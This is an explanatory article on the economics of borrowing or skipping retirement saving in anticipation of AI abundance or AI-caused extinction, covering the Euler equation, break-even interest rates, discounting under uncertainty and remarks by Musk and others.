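# Why AI abundance and AI doom both appear to recommend borrowing now

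## What is the case for borrowing before AI abundance or AI doom?

Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to transform the world within a few decades, but they disagree about whether humanity will survive the change. In AI abundance, AI raises output and consumption many times over within those decades, while in AI doom, it causes human extinction. Both prospects seem to favour spending now and paying later, because borrowers could easily repay their debts if AI made them far richer and would never repay them if it killed everyone. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish presented both arguments together in a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Others, including Elon Musk, have made one argument or the other in interviews, usually in remarks about retirement saving.

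### A loan of 100

Suppose a person who spends 10,000 a year borrows 100 today and owes 150 in twenty years, with both sums in today's purchasing power. The real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation, is about 2 per cent a year. A bank that charges 5 per cent when people expect prices to rise by 3 per cent is also charging about 2 per cent in real terms. The real rate measures how many goods the borrower gives up later for goods enjoyed now.

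Repaying a loan usually hurts less if the person is richer when it falls due. Economists describe this with marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption, which normally falls as people get richer. They commonly assume that someone with twice as much to spend gains half as much from an extra unit. On that assumption, a person who has become a hundred times richer loses as much wellbeing by repaying 150 as they would lose by paying 1.50 today.

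| Twenty years from now | Borrower's yearly spending | Cost of repaying 150, in wellbeing that today's money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| AI abundance, a hundred times richer | 1,000,000 | 1.50 |
| AI doom, nobody alive | none | 0 |
| Life much as now | 10,000 | 150 |
| A disaster that halves incomes | 5,000 | 300 |

In every row, the borrower gets 100 to spend today. In the top two rows, they give up almost nothing for it. If life goes on much as it does now, they pay 150 for it, which is a bad deal unless they are impatient enough to accept it.

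The bottom row is a survivable catastrophe, a disaster that leaves people alive but much poorer, with debts still owed. For a borrower, this is nearly the opposite of extinction. The zero in the doom row depends on everybody dying, lenders included. After a war or a collapse that kills some people and impoverishes the rest, the remaining lenders still want their money, and borrowers find each unit of it harder to give up. A person who fears that outcome has reason to save more, which economists call precautionary saving. Economists generally think that the risk of a survivable disaster therefore pushes real interest rates down, which is why Chow and colleagues separate such disasters from extinction when they discuss rates.

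Abundance and extinction favour borrowing for different reasons. Abundance favours it because of consumption smoothing, which means moving spending from times when one is richer to times when one is poorer. A worker who saves for retirement is smoothing, and so is a student who borrows against a future salary. Someone who expects to be a hundred times richer in twenty years has the same reason to borrow as the student, but a stronger one. Extinction favours borrowing because it lowers the chance that anyone will be alive later to repay debts or enjoy savings.

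Chow and colleagues illustrate the extinction half of the case with an extreme example. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and expects an unchanged income otherwise. If they borrow $10 at a real interest rate of zero, their expected repayment is only $5, because there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody will be alive to repay the loan. The loan stops being attractive only when the rate reaches 100 per cent, because they would then owe $20 and their expected repayment would equal the $10 they borrowed. This is their break-even interest rate, the real rate at which they gain nothing by borrowing or saving a little more. Anyone who can borrow below their own break-even rate has a reason to do so.

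Instead of taking the loan, the person in the table could spend 100 of savings that would have grown to 150, or skip a pension contribution of 100 that would have grown in the same way. Each of the three choices gives them 100 more today and leaves them 150 worse off in twenty years, so in this example giving up on retirement saving is equivalent to borrowing. In practice the two differ, because loans usually cost more than savings earn, and because a lender can pursue a borrower who has fallen on hard times, whereas saving too little doesn't create a debt.

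### Who has said it

At least one person who expects AI doom acts on that belief. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for The Atlantic, reported that Nate Soares puts no money into his 401(k), the standard American workplace retirement account, because he does not expect the world to be around. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, told Wong that he expects everything to be fully automated by the time he could draw on any retirement funds, if people are still around. His main reason for discounting retirement is therefore automation, though he also allows for extinction. Full automation would not necessarily bring abundance for everyone, because a person with neither wages nor savings could still be poor.

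Musk gave the best-known version of the abundance half in January 2026, on the Moonshots podcast. He told listeners "don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement" and said it won't matter in ten or twenty years, according to the transcript published by The Singju Post. The host, Peter Diamandis, interrupted with the doom half, "Either we're not going to be here", and Musk finished the sentence by adding that otherwise you won't need to save.

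Later retellings tend to drop the conditions Musk attached to his claim about retirement saving. He said saving for retirement becomes irrelevant if any of the things he and his hosts had been predicting are true, and earlier in the conversation he had assumed a "benign scenario" in which robots do whatever people want. He expected prices to fall as the output of goods grew faster than the money supply. He also expected social unrest along the way and admitted that he had not worked out how a "universal high income" would function. In July he told The Economist that money itself would be irrelevant by 2036, according to *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In October his claim about retirement still depended on what he called "super intelligent abundance", as IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* (2026) noted.

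Asked on Fox News whether he believed Musk's claim, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered "I do, but I think I would change the timeline", according to Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026). The timeline matters because the trustees of Social Security, the US state pension, project that its main trust fund will run out in 2032, which would trigger an automatic benefit cut of 22 per cent unless Congress acts. Someone who stopped saving because of a forecast that was right about abundance but fifteen years early would have to live through any such cut on whatever they had.

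Raw Story's *'Delusional': Elon Musk's latest vow bashed as pie in the sky* (2026) reported that senators of both parties dismissed the prediction within days. The investor Vinod Khosla, who is nearly as bullish on AI as Musk, objected on narrower grounds, writing that money would cease to matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". In an earlier essay, which Lichtenberg also describes, Khosla warned that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces economic instability. That is a serious worry for a borrower, because the relevant row of the table is their own spending, which might not rise even if the average rises a hundredfold.

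Musk's other claim is about the national debt. On Nikhil Kamath's podcast in November 2025, he called the US debt "insanely high" and said that AI and robotics were "pretty much the only thing" that would solve the problem, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He made a similar argument in an interview shared in December 2026, saying that "the only solution to not going bankrupt is superintelligence robots", as quoted by Welch (2026) in *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'*. Musk is describing how the country could escape debts it already owes, which he thinks will otherwise ruin it, and is not recommending that anyone borrow.

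### Three claims that sound alike

A prediction about interest rates, advice to a person and advice to a government are separate claims, though they are easy to confuse. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

The essay by Chow and colleagues mainly concerns the prediction that if savers in general came to expect either abundance or extinction, they would save less and try to borrow more. Lendable money would become scarce and real interest rates would rise, as the standard model of saving shows precisely. Yet the real rate on thirty-year US government debt was only 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues thought that either markets did not expect transformative AI for at least thirty years or markets were wrong, and they leaned towards the first explanation.

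The argument gives a person reason to borrow only if they expect abundance or doom and lenders do not, a condition that popular versions leave out. If a borrower and lenders all put the chance of extinction next year at 50 per cent, the lenders would charge 100 per cent interest and the loan would bring no gain. So the more widely people believe the argument, the less anyone can profit from it. Chow and colleagues say that a person whose break-even rate is above the market rate should "save less or even borrow today", but that they are not asking philanthropists to rethink their plans from the ground up. They also distinguish borrowing from betting that interest rates will rise. The bet pays only if rates rise before a catastrophe, whereas a borrower has the use of the money even if rates never rise.

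Their prediction seems to clash with something Musk said. When he and Kamath discussed the debt, Kamath suggested that deflation would follow within about three years, that interest rates would then go to zero, and that the debt would become a smaller problem. Musk replied that this was most likely the case. (Pringle (2025), in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve*, attributed the whole line to Musk.) But an interest rate of zero, before adjusting for prices, can still be a high real rate. If prices fall by 5 per cent a year, a loan at zero interest carries a real rate of about 5 per cent, because every dollar repaid buys more than the dollar borrowed. Deflation of this kind increases the real burden of existing dollar debts. A government could still carry them comfortably if its tax revenue grew faster than the real interest rate, but the revenue growth would make the debt manageable,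 not the zero interest rate.

A person who borrows and guesses wrong mostly harms themselves, but some of the people who repay a government's debt will have been children, or unborn, when it spent the money. Governments must also refinance old debt at the market rate when it comes due, so one that expected rates to rise would have to weigh higher interest costs against the extra revenue from AI growth. It is disputed whether that growth would cover these costs. *Elon Musk says AI is the only way* (Pringle, 2026) describes a Brookings study that questions Musk's confidence that it would.

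### Where the argument might fail

The case for borrowing rests entirely on the top two rows of the table, abundance and extinction. Most people, asked what the world will look like in twenty years, would describe something in between, such as ordinary growth, a slump or a survivable catastrophe, and in nearly all of these futures the debt is a real burden. The economist Allison Schrager made this point against Musk in a Bloomberg column of January 2026, which Advisor Perspectives republished. She writes that AI might resemble the railways and electricity, which transformed life while US growth averaged just under 2 per cent a year between 1850 and 1929. It might speed up innovation itself and cure cancer, in which case people would live longer and need money for more years of retirement. Or the data centres might not pay off, and the stock market might fall and take years to recover. Schrager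 sees saving as a hedge against this uncertainty. She grants that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but says that this possibility should not dictate anyone's retirement strategy. However, a risk too small to dictate a decision can still be large enough to shift it. Her most optimistic scenario also falls well short of the abundance Musk has in mind, so she is mostly disputing his forecast and only partly his reasoning from it. Settling the dispute would require probabilities, which neither of them gives.

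Another worry is that the doom half takes the chance of extinction as given. If money can lower that chance, a person who borrows for a holiday has passed up a use of the money that might have been worth far more. Chow and colleagues joke that one might borrow to fund "wild parties" and then propose philanthropy, including AI safety work, as the natural alternative use for the loan. Oddly, the better the safety work succeeds, the more likely it is that someone will be alive to repay the debt. If the most useful safety projects do not exist yet, reducible risk could even be a reason to save money for later.

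Diminishing returns also weaken the case for larger loans. The loan in the table is only 1 per cent of a year's spending. Suppose the same person instead borrows 10,000 and doubles this year's spending. By the rule used above, the last unit borrowed adds only half as much wellbeing as the first, and if life stays much as it is now, they will owe 15,000, or a year and a half of their usual spending. Philanthropists face the same limit, because once the best projects are funded, the next grant goes to a weaker one.

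## Why does the standard model of saving treat growth and extinction alike?

A small loan is worth taking if the money adds more wellbeing today than the repayment will take away later. Economists write this comparison as the Euler equation, and nearly every modern model of saving and interest rates contains some version of it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use the equation in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, an academic version of their essay, to show that expected abundance and expected extinction push real interest rates in the same direction. The same equation gives each person's break-even rate.

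### One unit lent for a year

We start with a lender because a borrower faces the same calculation in reverse. Suppose a person gives up one unit of consumption today and lends it for a year at a real interest rate r. They lose the marginal utility of consumption today, u′(c₀), where c₀ is what they consume this year.

Next year they get back 1 + r units, and each one adds u′(c₁) to their wellbeing, where c₁ is next year's consumption. Two things make the repayment worth less than that. People may care less about next year's wellbeing merely because it comes later, so economists divide it by 1 + ρ, where ρ (rho) is pure time preference. The repayment also does nobody any good if nobody is alive to spend it, so they multiply it by 1 − p, where p is the chance of extinction within the year. The lender breaks even when the cost equals the benefit:

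u′(c₀) = (1 − p) × (1 + r) × u′(c₁) ÷ (1 + ρ)

If next year's consumption is uncertain, u′(c₁) stands for the average marginal utility over the futures in which someone is alive. When the rate on offer is lower than the equation requires, the person does better by borrowing. When it is higher, they do better by lending. (Readers who check the paper will find δ in place of 1 − p. The text introduces δ as the probability of death, but the equation only works if it is the probability of survival.)

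To get an interest rate out of this, economists need a rule for how fast marginal utility falls. The usual one makes it proportional to c^(−η), where η (eta) is curvature. The loan of 100 described earlier assumed that η is 1. When η is 2, someone with twice as much to spend gains only a quarter as much from an extra unit, instead of half. If consumption grows by a fraction g over the year, the break-even condition becomes:

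1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^η ÷ (1 − p)

The earlier example of a 50 per cent chance of extinction next year is the case with no growth and no time preference. There, 1 + r is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, so the interest rate is 100 per cent.

When the rates are small, multiplying these terms gives nearly the same answer as adding them, and if all the rates compound continuously, the addition is exact:

r = ρ + ηg + h

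Here h is the extinction hazard, the continuous yearly rate that corresponds to p. Without h, this is the Ramsey rule. Chow and colleagues include extinction in ρ and write 1/σ for η, where σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between dates.

For a loan of several years, g and h are averages over the life of the loan, so the timing of growth within that period does not matter. Suppose consumption grows by 1 per cent a year for eight years and then by 30 per cent a year for two. Average growth is 6.8 per cent, so with ρ at 1 per cent and η at 1, the break-even rate on a ten-year loan is 7.8 per cent. Events after the loan falls due do not affect the rate. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the host asked whether the eventual death of the universe should make interest rates very high. Halperin agreed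 that the rate would be infinite, but only on loans lasting until then.

### Growth of 30 per cent or a hazard of 29 per cent

Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1 per cent and η at 1 in their benchmark. If consumption per person grows by 1 per cent a year, the rule gives a real interest rate of 2 per cent, which they considered close to the actual level in rich countries. If AI raises growth to 30 per cent, the rule gives 31 per cent. They take the 30 per cent from the researcher Tom Davidson, who uses it to define explosive growth, and treat it as a rough approximation. For comparison, real rates in the data behind their original essay never went above 5 per cent.

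Extinction risk could produce the same 31 per cent with growth still at 1 per cent. Time preference and growth would together contribute 2 points, so the extinction hazard would have to be 29 per cent a year. That means roughly a 25 per cent chance of extinction within one year and a 94 per cent chance within ten.

A lender would value a promise of repayment the same under rapid growth as under a high risk of extinction. After ten years of 30 per cent growth, compounding continuously, people are about twenty times richer, so an extra unit of consumption does them a twentieth as much good as it would today. After ten years with a 29 per cent hazard, there is about a 5.5 per cent chance that anyone is alive, and the survivors would be slightly richer than people are now. Multiplying that chance by the slightly lower value of an extra unit to the survivors also gives about a twentieth, and the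 interest rate depends only on this product.

Less extreme beliefs about doom raise the break-even interest rate by less than one might expect. Someone who gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next twenty years is assuming an average hazard of about 3.5 per cent a year, which raises their break-even rate on a twenty-year loan from 2 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. A person with no fear of extinction would have the same break-even rate if they expected to be about two and a half times richer in twenty years, far short of AI abundance.

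Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, treat the two extremes as a single event. Their model has a date, T, after which assets no longer affect anyone's wellbeing, either because everyone is dead or because everyone can consume without limit. Bond prices are the same in both cases, since extra consumption is worth nothing to people who are dead or already have all they could want. It is therefore impossible to tell from bond prices alone which of the two investors expect, or to distinguish either from a change in ordinary growth. In their estimate of what investors learn from an average AI model release, with curvature set at 2, the same movement in yields could reflect a change of 0.049 percentage points in expected growth or of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of reaching T.

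### Where growth and extinction differ

Growth affects the break-even rate only because marginal utility falls as people get richer, so its effect depends on η. Chow and colleagues report that economists usually set σ somewhere between 0.2 and 2, which puts η between 0.5 and 5. The table applies the rule across that range, with ρ at 1 per cent.

| Break-even real rate, per cent | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 5 |
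|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 1 per cent, no extinction risk | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Growth of 30 per cent, no extinction risk | 16 | 31 | 61 | 151 |
| Growth of 1 per cent, hazard of 29 per cent | 30.5 | 31 | 32 | 35 |

The rate under rapid growth varies almost tenfold across the table, whereas the rate under extinction risk barely changes, and only because of the 1 per cent growth. If η were zero, growth would give no reason to borrow. Anything else that kept marginal utility high while people got richer, such as desirable new goods or a wish to keep up with others, would also weaken the case for borrowing. None of this affects the extinction term, because extinction removes the repayment date, whatever a unit of consumption would have been worth then.

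Extinction, unlike an ordinary death, also removes the reason to save for heirs, because they die too. In the Mercatus interview, Halperin said that people who expect to die next year have no reason to save unless they want to leave something to others. Many people do, and a parent with a fatal illness may save more for that reason.

Growth and extinction also differ in how uncertainty about them affects the interest rate. If growth is uncertain, the average in the Euler equation gives extra weight to futures in which people turn out poor, because a unit of consumption matters more to them there. When the possible growth rates follow a bell curve around g, the rule becomes r = ρ + ηg − ½η²Var + h, where Var is the variance of growth. The deduction represents precautionary saving, and it can be large. Suppose η is 2, ρ and h together add 1 point, and people expect growth of 5 per cent with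 a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Growth adds 10 points to the rate and uncertainty subtracts 8, so the rate is 3 per cent, the same as it would be with certain growth of 1 per cent. The risk of a survivable catastrophe would lower the rate in the same way. Extinction does not enter the deduction, because for a loan with a fixed repayment date, only the overall chance of reaching that date matters.

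In a model by Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter, average growth rises from 2 to 7 per cent a year, but the risk-free interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. The simple rule with η at 1 predicts a rise of 5 points. The newsletter attributes the small increase to heavy precautionary saving against uncertainty about the boom. The model leaves out the possibility that AI does great harm, so it tests only the abundance half of the argument.

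Growth and extinction risk also leave borrowers in different positions afterwards. Suppose two people each have 100 to spend this year and can borrow at 2 per cent, with ρ at 1 per cent and η at 1. The first is certain to have 130 next year. The second will have 101, but faces the 29 per cent hazard. If each borrows until the Euler equation holds, both borrow about 14 and spend about 114 this year. The first can then spend about 115 next year, but the second, if still alive, can spend only about 86. Even if the second person is right about the hazard, they have a 75 per cent chance of living through that lean year.

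Curvature affects how much the second person borrows, but not their break-even rate on the first unit borrowed. With η at 2, the first person's loan barely changes, but the second person's falls by half, to about 7, because higher curvature makes people less willing to accept such a drop in spending.

### Borrowing limits, generations and attitudes to risk

The derivation so far treats the whole economy as one long-lived household that can borrow and save freely. Chow and colleagues check whether their conclusion holds in more realistic models, mostly by using other economists' results.

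Many people cannot borrow as much as they would like. In a benchmark model by the economist Iván Werning, households face risks to their own incomes and none can borrow, so the interest rate depends on the household that most wants to save. The rule becomes r = ρ + ηg − γ, where γ reflects that household's income risk. Interest rates are lower at every growth rate, but an extra point of growth or hazard raises them by exactly as much as before. This result assumes that households' individual risks do not change with the state of the economy. When they do, the formula is more complicated, though Chow and colleagues find that higher future consumption still raises the rate, all else equal. A household at its borrowing limit cannot borrow more, even if its break-even rate is far above the market rate.

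All else may not be equal if AI changes who is rich. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets. If the people who buy safe bonds do not share in those gains, or their labour loses value, their consumption may fall while the total rises. This is compatible with the Euler equation, but g must then be the consumption growth of the people who set the price of bonds, not the growth of the economy. For an individual borrower, likewise, g is the growth of their own spending. Chow and colleagues argued in their original essay that even if only a small elite became extremely rich, its wish to spend early would largely determine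 the interest rate, because markets weight investors by wealth. Maresca's result suggests that this depends on which assets the elite wants to hold.

In overlapping generations models, people live for a limited time and new generations replace them. Chow and colleagues use a simple version in which everyone lives for two periods and η is 1. They find that the interest rate r equals ρ + g plus a term that depends on population growth and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. The interest rate again rises one for one with growth, and a higher risk of death also raises it directly.

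Another weakness of the standard model is that it uses η for both dislike of risk and dislike of consumption that is uneven over time, though a person could easily have one without the other. Recursive preferences separate the two. In models that use them, dislike of uneven consumption governs how growth affects interest rates, according to work by Flynn, Schmidt and Toda that Chow and colleagues cite. The effect of extinction risk is unchanged.

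Chow and colleagues conclude that a higher risk of death raises real interest rates in all these models, but that growth does so only if it lowers marginal utility. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, summarise the paper's June 2026 revision in similar terms, with either rapid growth or existential risk raising long-term real rates through consumption smoothing. Andrews and Farboodi describe the paper's appendix as also covering models in which higher expected growth from AI could leave real yields flat or even lower them.

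### Why the advice depends on the rate on offer

If everyone expects growth of 30 per cent while banks still offer loans at 2 per cent, everyone wants to borrow and nobody wants to lend. A lender would be giving up consumption while relatively poor in return for consumption when rich, and in the benchmark would demand 31 per cent interest to do so. As rates rise towards that level, borrowers drop out, and at 31 per cent an extra loan brings no gain to anyone. If the economy's output this year is fixed, people cannot all consume more, so only the interest rate changes.

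Expected extinction works in the same way, as the earlier example of lenders who charge 100 per cent showed.

For someone with the same ρ and η as the average investor, and whose own prospects match the average, the gap between their break-even rate and the market rate is therefore:

η × (growth they expect − growth the market expects) + (hazard they expect − hazard the market expects)

In the benchmark, someone who expects growth of 10 per cent has a break-even rate of 11 per cent. If other investors expect growth of 1 per cent, the market rate is 2 per cent and this person should borrow. If other investors expect growth of 15 per cent, the market rate is 16 per cent and the same person should lend, despite still expecting AI to make them much richer. A pessimist could likewise do better by saving if other investors are more worried about extinction than the pessimist is.

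People who agree about AI can still gain by borrowing from and lending to each other if AI would affect them differently. The owner of an AI company might borrow from a translator who expects to lose work, since the owner's spending will grow and the translator's may shrink. But this gives the translator a reason to save, whereas popular versions of the argument tend to be advice for everyone to borrow.

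AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres. In the Mercatus interview, Halperin cited a Meta bond of about $27 billion and said that this demand is probably raising interest rates already. Chow and colleagues note that even if consumers ignore the future completely, rates will reflect it as long as investors in financial markets anticipate it. A household that expects abundance therefore needs to be more far-sighted than bond traders, not just its neighbours. It also needs a fixed rate, because a lender could raise the rate on a variable loan as soon as market rates rose.

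The market's expectations are hard to infer from interest rates. In their original essay, Chow and colleagues calculated that with steady growth of 1.8 per cent and no prospect of transformative AI, the rule gives a real rate of 2.8 per cent, while the actual thirty-year rate in the United States was 1.6 per cent. They attributed the gap to the simplicity of the model, which omits precautionary saving among other things, so the gap need not mean that the market was too gloomy about growth. A borrower with an uncertain income also needs precautionary saving, so the rule overstates their break-even rate too.

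## How much borrowing is justified once every future is weighed?

Someone who takes both abundance and doom seriously expects one of several very different futures rather than a single steady growth rate. To find their break-even interest rate, they have to give each future a probability and work out how much repaying a loan would hurt in it.

### Three futures and one loan

Suppose a loan falls due in twenty years, ρ is 1 per cent and η is 1. The borrower sees a 50 per cent chance of ordinary growth, in which their spending grows at 1.5 per cent a year, a 30 per cent chance of abundance, in which it grows at 30 per cent a year, and a 20 per cent chance of extinction before the loan falls due. All rates compound continuously.

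| Future | Probability | Spending in twenty years, as a multiple of today's | Wellbeing lost by repaying one unit | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 50% | 1.35 | 0.741 | 0.370 |
| AI abundance | 30% | 403 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 |
| AI doom | 20% | none | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.371. A promise to repay one unit therefore costs the borrower, on average, as much wellbeing as giving up 0.371 units today. Twenty years of time preference at 1 per cent reduces this to 0.304. The borrower breaks even if they owe 1 ÷ 0.304, or about 3.3 units, for each unit borrowed, which is an interest rate of about 6.0 per cent a year. In general, with T for the years to repayment and pᵢ and gᵢ for the probability and growth rate of each future in which people survive:

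r = ρ − (1 ÷ T) × ln(sum of pᵢ × e^(−ηgᵢT))

If ordinary growth were certain, the break-even rate would be 2.5 per cent, so abundance and doom together add about 3.5 points. The speed of growth under abundance hardly matters. If it were 10 per cent instead of 30, the break-even rate would still be about 5.4 per cent. How the borrower divides the 50 per cent probability between abundance and doom also doesn't matter, because repayment costs almost nothing in either future, and ordinary growth accounts for 99.8 per cent of the loan's expected cost.

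The possibility of ordinary growth also limits the size of the loan. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of either abundance or doom, spends 10,000 a year, can borrow at 2.5 per cent, and will repay the whole debt out of one year's spending. Even at this low rate, they should borrow only about 2,900, which is less than four months' spending. They will owe about 4,800 when they repay it. Under ordinary growth, this would reduce their spending that year from 13,500 to 8,700, which is less than they spend now. Borrowing more would lower their expected wellbeing.

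### Why average growth gives the wrong answer

Putting averages into the simple rule, r = ρ + ηg + h, gives a break-even rate more than twice the correct figure. If humanity survives, ordinary growth has a probability of 62.5 per cent and abundance 37.5 per cent, so average growth is 12.2 per cent. A 20 per cent chance of extinction over twenty years is a hazard of about 1.1 per cent a year. With time preference added, the break-even rate comes to 14.3 per cent. Someone who borrowed 100 at that rate would owe about 1,750 after twenty years, and the expected loss of wellbeing from repaying it would be more than five times the gain from the loan.

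The shortcut goes wrong because it assumes growth of 12.2 per cent, which occurs in none of the three futures. At that rate, the borrower would be eleven times richer after twenty years and could repay easily. The actual borrower will be either four hundred times richer and hardly notice the debt, or about a third richer and find it a heavy burden.

Rendall (2019), in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, criticises a similar step in climate economics. An ecological fallacy treats the average of a group as if it described each member. Economists often give less weight to future climate damage because people will be richer on average, but Rendall points out that people will be poorer in some possible futures, where the damage would matter most. He imagines a hospital error that gives one man treatment for severe pain but deprives ten million healthy people of a chocolate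 each. The chocolates contain a vaccine, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a virus will mutate and kill everyone who has not been vaccinated. The ten million are better off than the patient on average, but that does not justify his ignoring an expected 100,000 deaths.

Rendall's remedy is to assess each future separately before weighting it by its probability, as the table above does for a loan. He would also disregard most burdens on people who will be much better off anyway. The table nearly does this without a special rule, because repaying a unit under abundance counts for only 0.0025.

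The same mistake can arise with interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, examined how to value a distant payment today across several scenarios, each with its own rate. He argued for averaging the discount factors (the present value of one future dollar in each scenario) rather than the rates. In the loan example, the discount factor is 0.607 under ordinary growth, 0.002 under abundance and zero under extinction. Their probability-weighted average is again 0.304, equivalent to a discount rate of 6.0 per cent a year.

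The economist Christian Gollier found that an apparently equally sensible method gives a very different answer. It averages what a unit invested now will become, instead of what a future unit is worth now. At the break-even interest rate for each surviving future, one unit grows to 1.65 under ordinary growth and to 493 under abundance. Setting extinction aside, the average corresponds to a rate of 26 per cent a year, whereas Weitzman's method gives 4.8 per cent.

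*How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman, 2009) showed that the two methods agree when each future is weighted by marginal utility as well as probability. An extra unit of consumption is worth so little under abundance that that future's weight falls from 37.5 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Gollier's method then also gives a rate of 4.8 per cent, and adding the extinction hazard brings it back to 6.0 per cent.

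In Gollier and Weitzman's model, people learn the true interest rate and adjust their spending immediately after making the decision. Weitzman's original rule, which uses unadjusted probabilities, is then exact if η is 1. In the loan example, the borrower doesn't learn which future is coming until later, so their spending today is the same whichever future it is, and unadjusted probabilities work for any η.

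The shortcut would still fail if we subtracted a term for the variance of growth, as in the earlier formula for precautionary saving. *Socially efficient discounting under ambiguity aversion* (Gierlinger and Gollier, 2010) shows that when people are unsure of a growth rate that will persist, the deduction increases with the length of the loan. Over twenty years, it would be 19 percentage points here, and the break-even rate would be −4.7 per cent. But the formula assumes that growth follows a bell curve, and a bell curve with the same average and spread would include almost a one-in-five chance that the borrower's spending shrinks over the twenty years, which happens in none of the three futures.

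### A ceiling on the effect of abundance and doom

In the example, abundance and doom raise the break-even rate by about 3.5 points, and no amount of extra growth under abundance would raise it noticeably further. This limit follows from the probability of the middle scenarios, which are all the futures between abundance and extinction. Here p is that probability, and M is the average wellbeing lost by repaying one unit in those futures.

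If the middle scenarios were certain, repaying a unit would cost M. Once abundance and doom are possible, the expected cost is p × M plus whatever the repayment costs under abundance. That last amount can be tiny but never negative, so abundance and doom can at most reduce the expected cost from M to p × M. A borrower could then owe up to 1 ÷ p times as much for each unit borrowed. Spread over T years, this gives:

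highest possible increase in the break-even rate = ln(1 ÷ p) ÷ T

With p at 50 per cent and T at twenty years, the ceiling is 3.47 percentage points, whatever the value of η and however rich people become. The borrower would get the same increase if they expected extinction in every future where they now expect abundance.

| Ceiling, in percentage points | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
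|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle scenarios 90% likely | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Middle scenarios 75% likely | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Middle scenarios 50% likely | 13.9 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Middle scenarios 25% likely | 27.7 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Middle scenarios 10% likely | 46.1 | 23.0 | 11.5 | 7.7 |

The high figures for short loans need some care, because few people who see a 50 per cent chance of abundance or doom within twenty years see the same chance within five. If the chance of leaving the middle scenarios is constant at about 3.5 per cent a year, the ceiling is 3.5 points for a loan of any length. A short loan may also fall well below its ceiling, because five years of 30 per cent growth makes people only about 4.5 times richer.

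The ceiling does fall with time for someone who thinks the next ten years will settle the matter. If they put the probability of the middle scenarios at 50 per cent from then on, the ceiling is 6.9 points for a ten-year loan, 3.5 for a twenty-year loan and 2.3 for a thirty-year loan. This is an instance of Weitzman's main result. As the payment date moves further away, futures with high interest rates contribute less to the average discount factor, and the overall rate falls towards the lowest rate among the scenarios. Weitzman had climate change and other long-term environmental problems in mind. Freeman, Groom and Pizer say that Britain and France have adopted declining discount rates, and they credit the idea to him.

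A borrower can also use the formula to work out how confident they must be of abundance or doom to justify a loan. Suppose their break-even rate would be 2.5 per cent if the middle scenarios were certain. To justify a twenty-year loan at a real rate of 5 per cent, they must think abundance or doom at least 39 per cent likely. At 8 per cent, the minimum rises to 67 per cent. Both minimums assume that the middle scenarios include nothing worse than ordinary growth.

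### A one-in-ten chance of being much poorer

In some of the middle scenarios, the borrower is also poorer than today, as in the long market slump in the Schrager column that Advisor Perspectives republished. A survivable catastrophe could be far worse. Suppose it leaves the borrower with half of today's spending when the loan falls due. If η is 2, each unit of spending is then worth four times as much to them as it is today.

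| Break-even rate with η = 2 | Ordinary growth | Survivable catastrophe | Abundance | Extinction | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth certain | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| The three futures used so far | 50% | 0% | 30% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Ten points moved to survivable catastrophe | 40% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 3.4% |
| Ten points moved to extinction | 40% | 0% | 30% | 30% | 8.6% |

Moving 10 points of probability from ordinary growth to a survivable catastrophe cuts the break-even rate from 7.5 to 3.4 per cent. If the market rate is 4 per cent, the advice changes from borrowing to saving. A person who spends 10,000 a year, and again repays the debt out of a single year's spending, should borrow about 1,240 before the change and save about 140 after it, even though they still put the chance of abundance or doom at 50 per cent.

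The catastrophe has only a 10 per cent probability but accounts for about 65 per cent of the expected cost of repayment, because each unit repaid costs 4 in that future, against 0.55 under ordinary growth. If the borrower thought abundance and doom impossible and kept the same four-to-one odds between ordinary growth and catastrophe, their break-even rate would be about −0.1 per cent, and they would save even if their savings slowly lost value. The ceiling still applies, and abundance and doom again add 3.5 points, but to a much lower starting rate.

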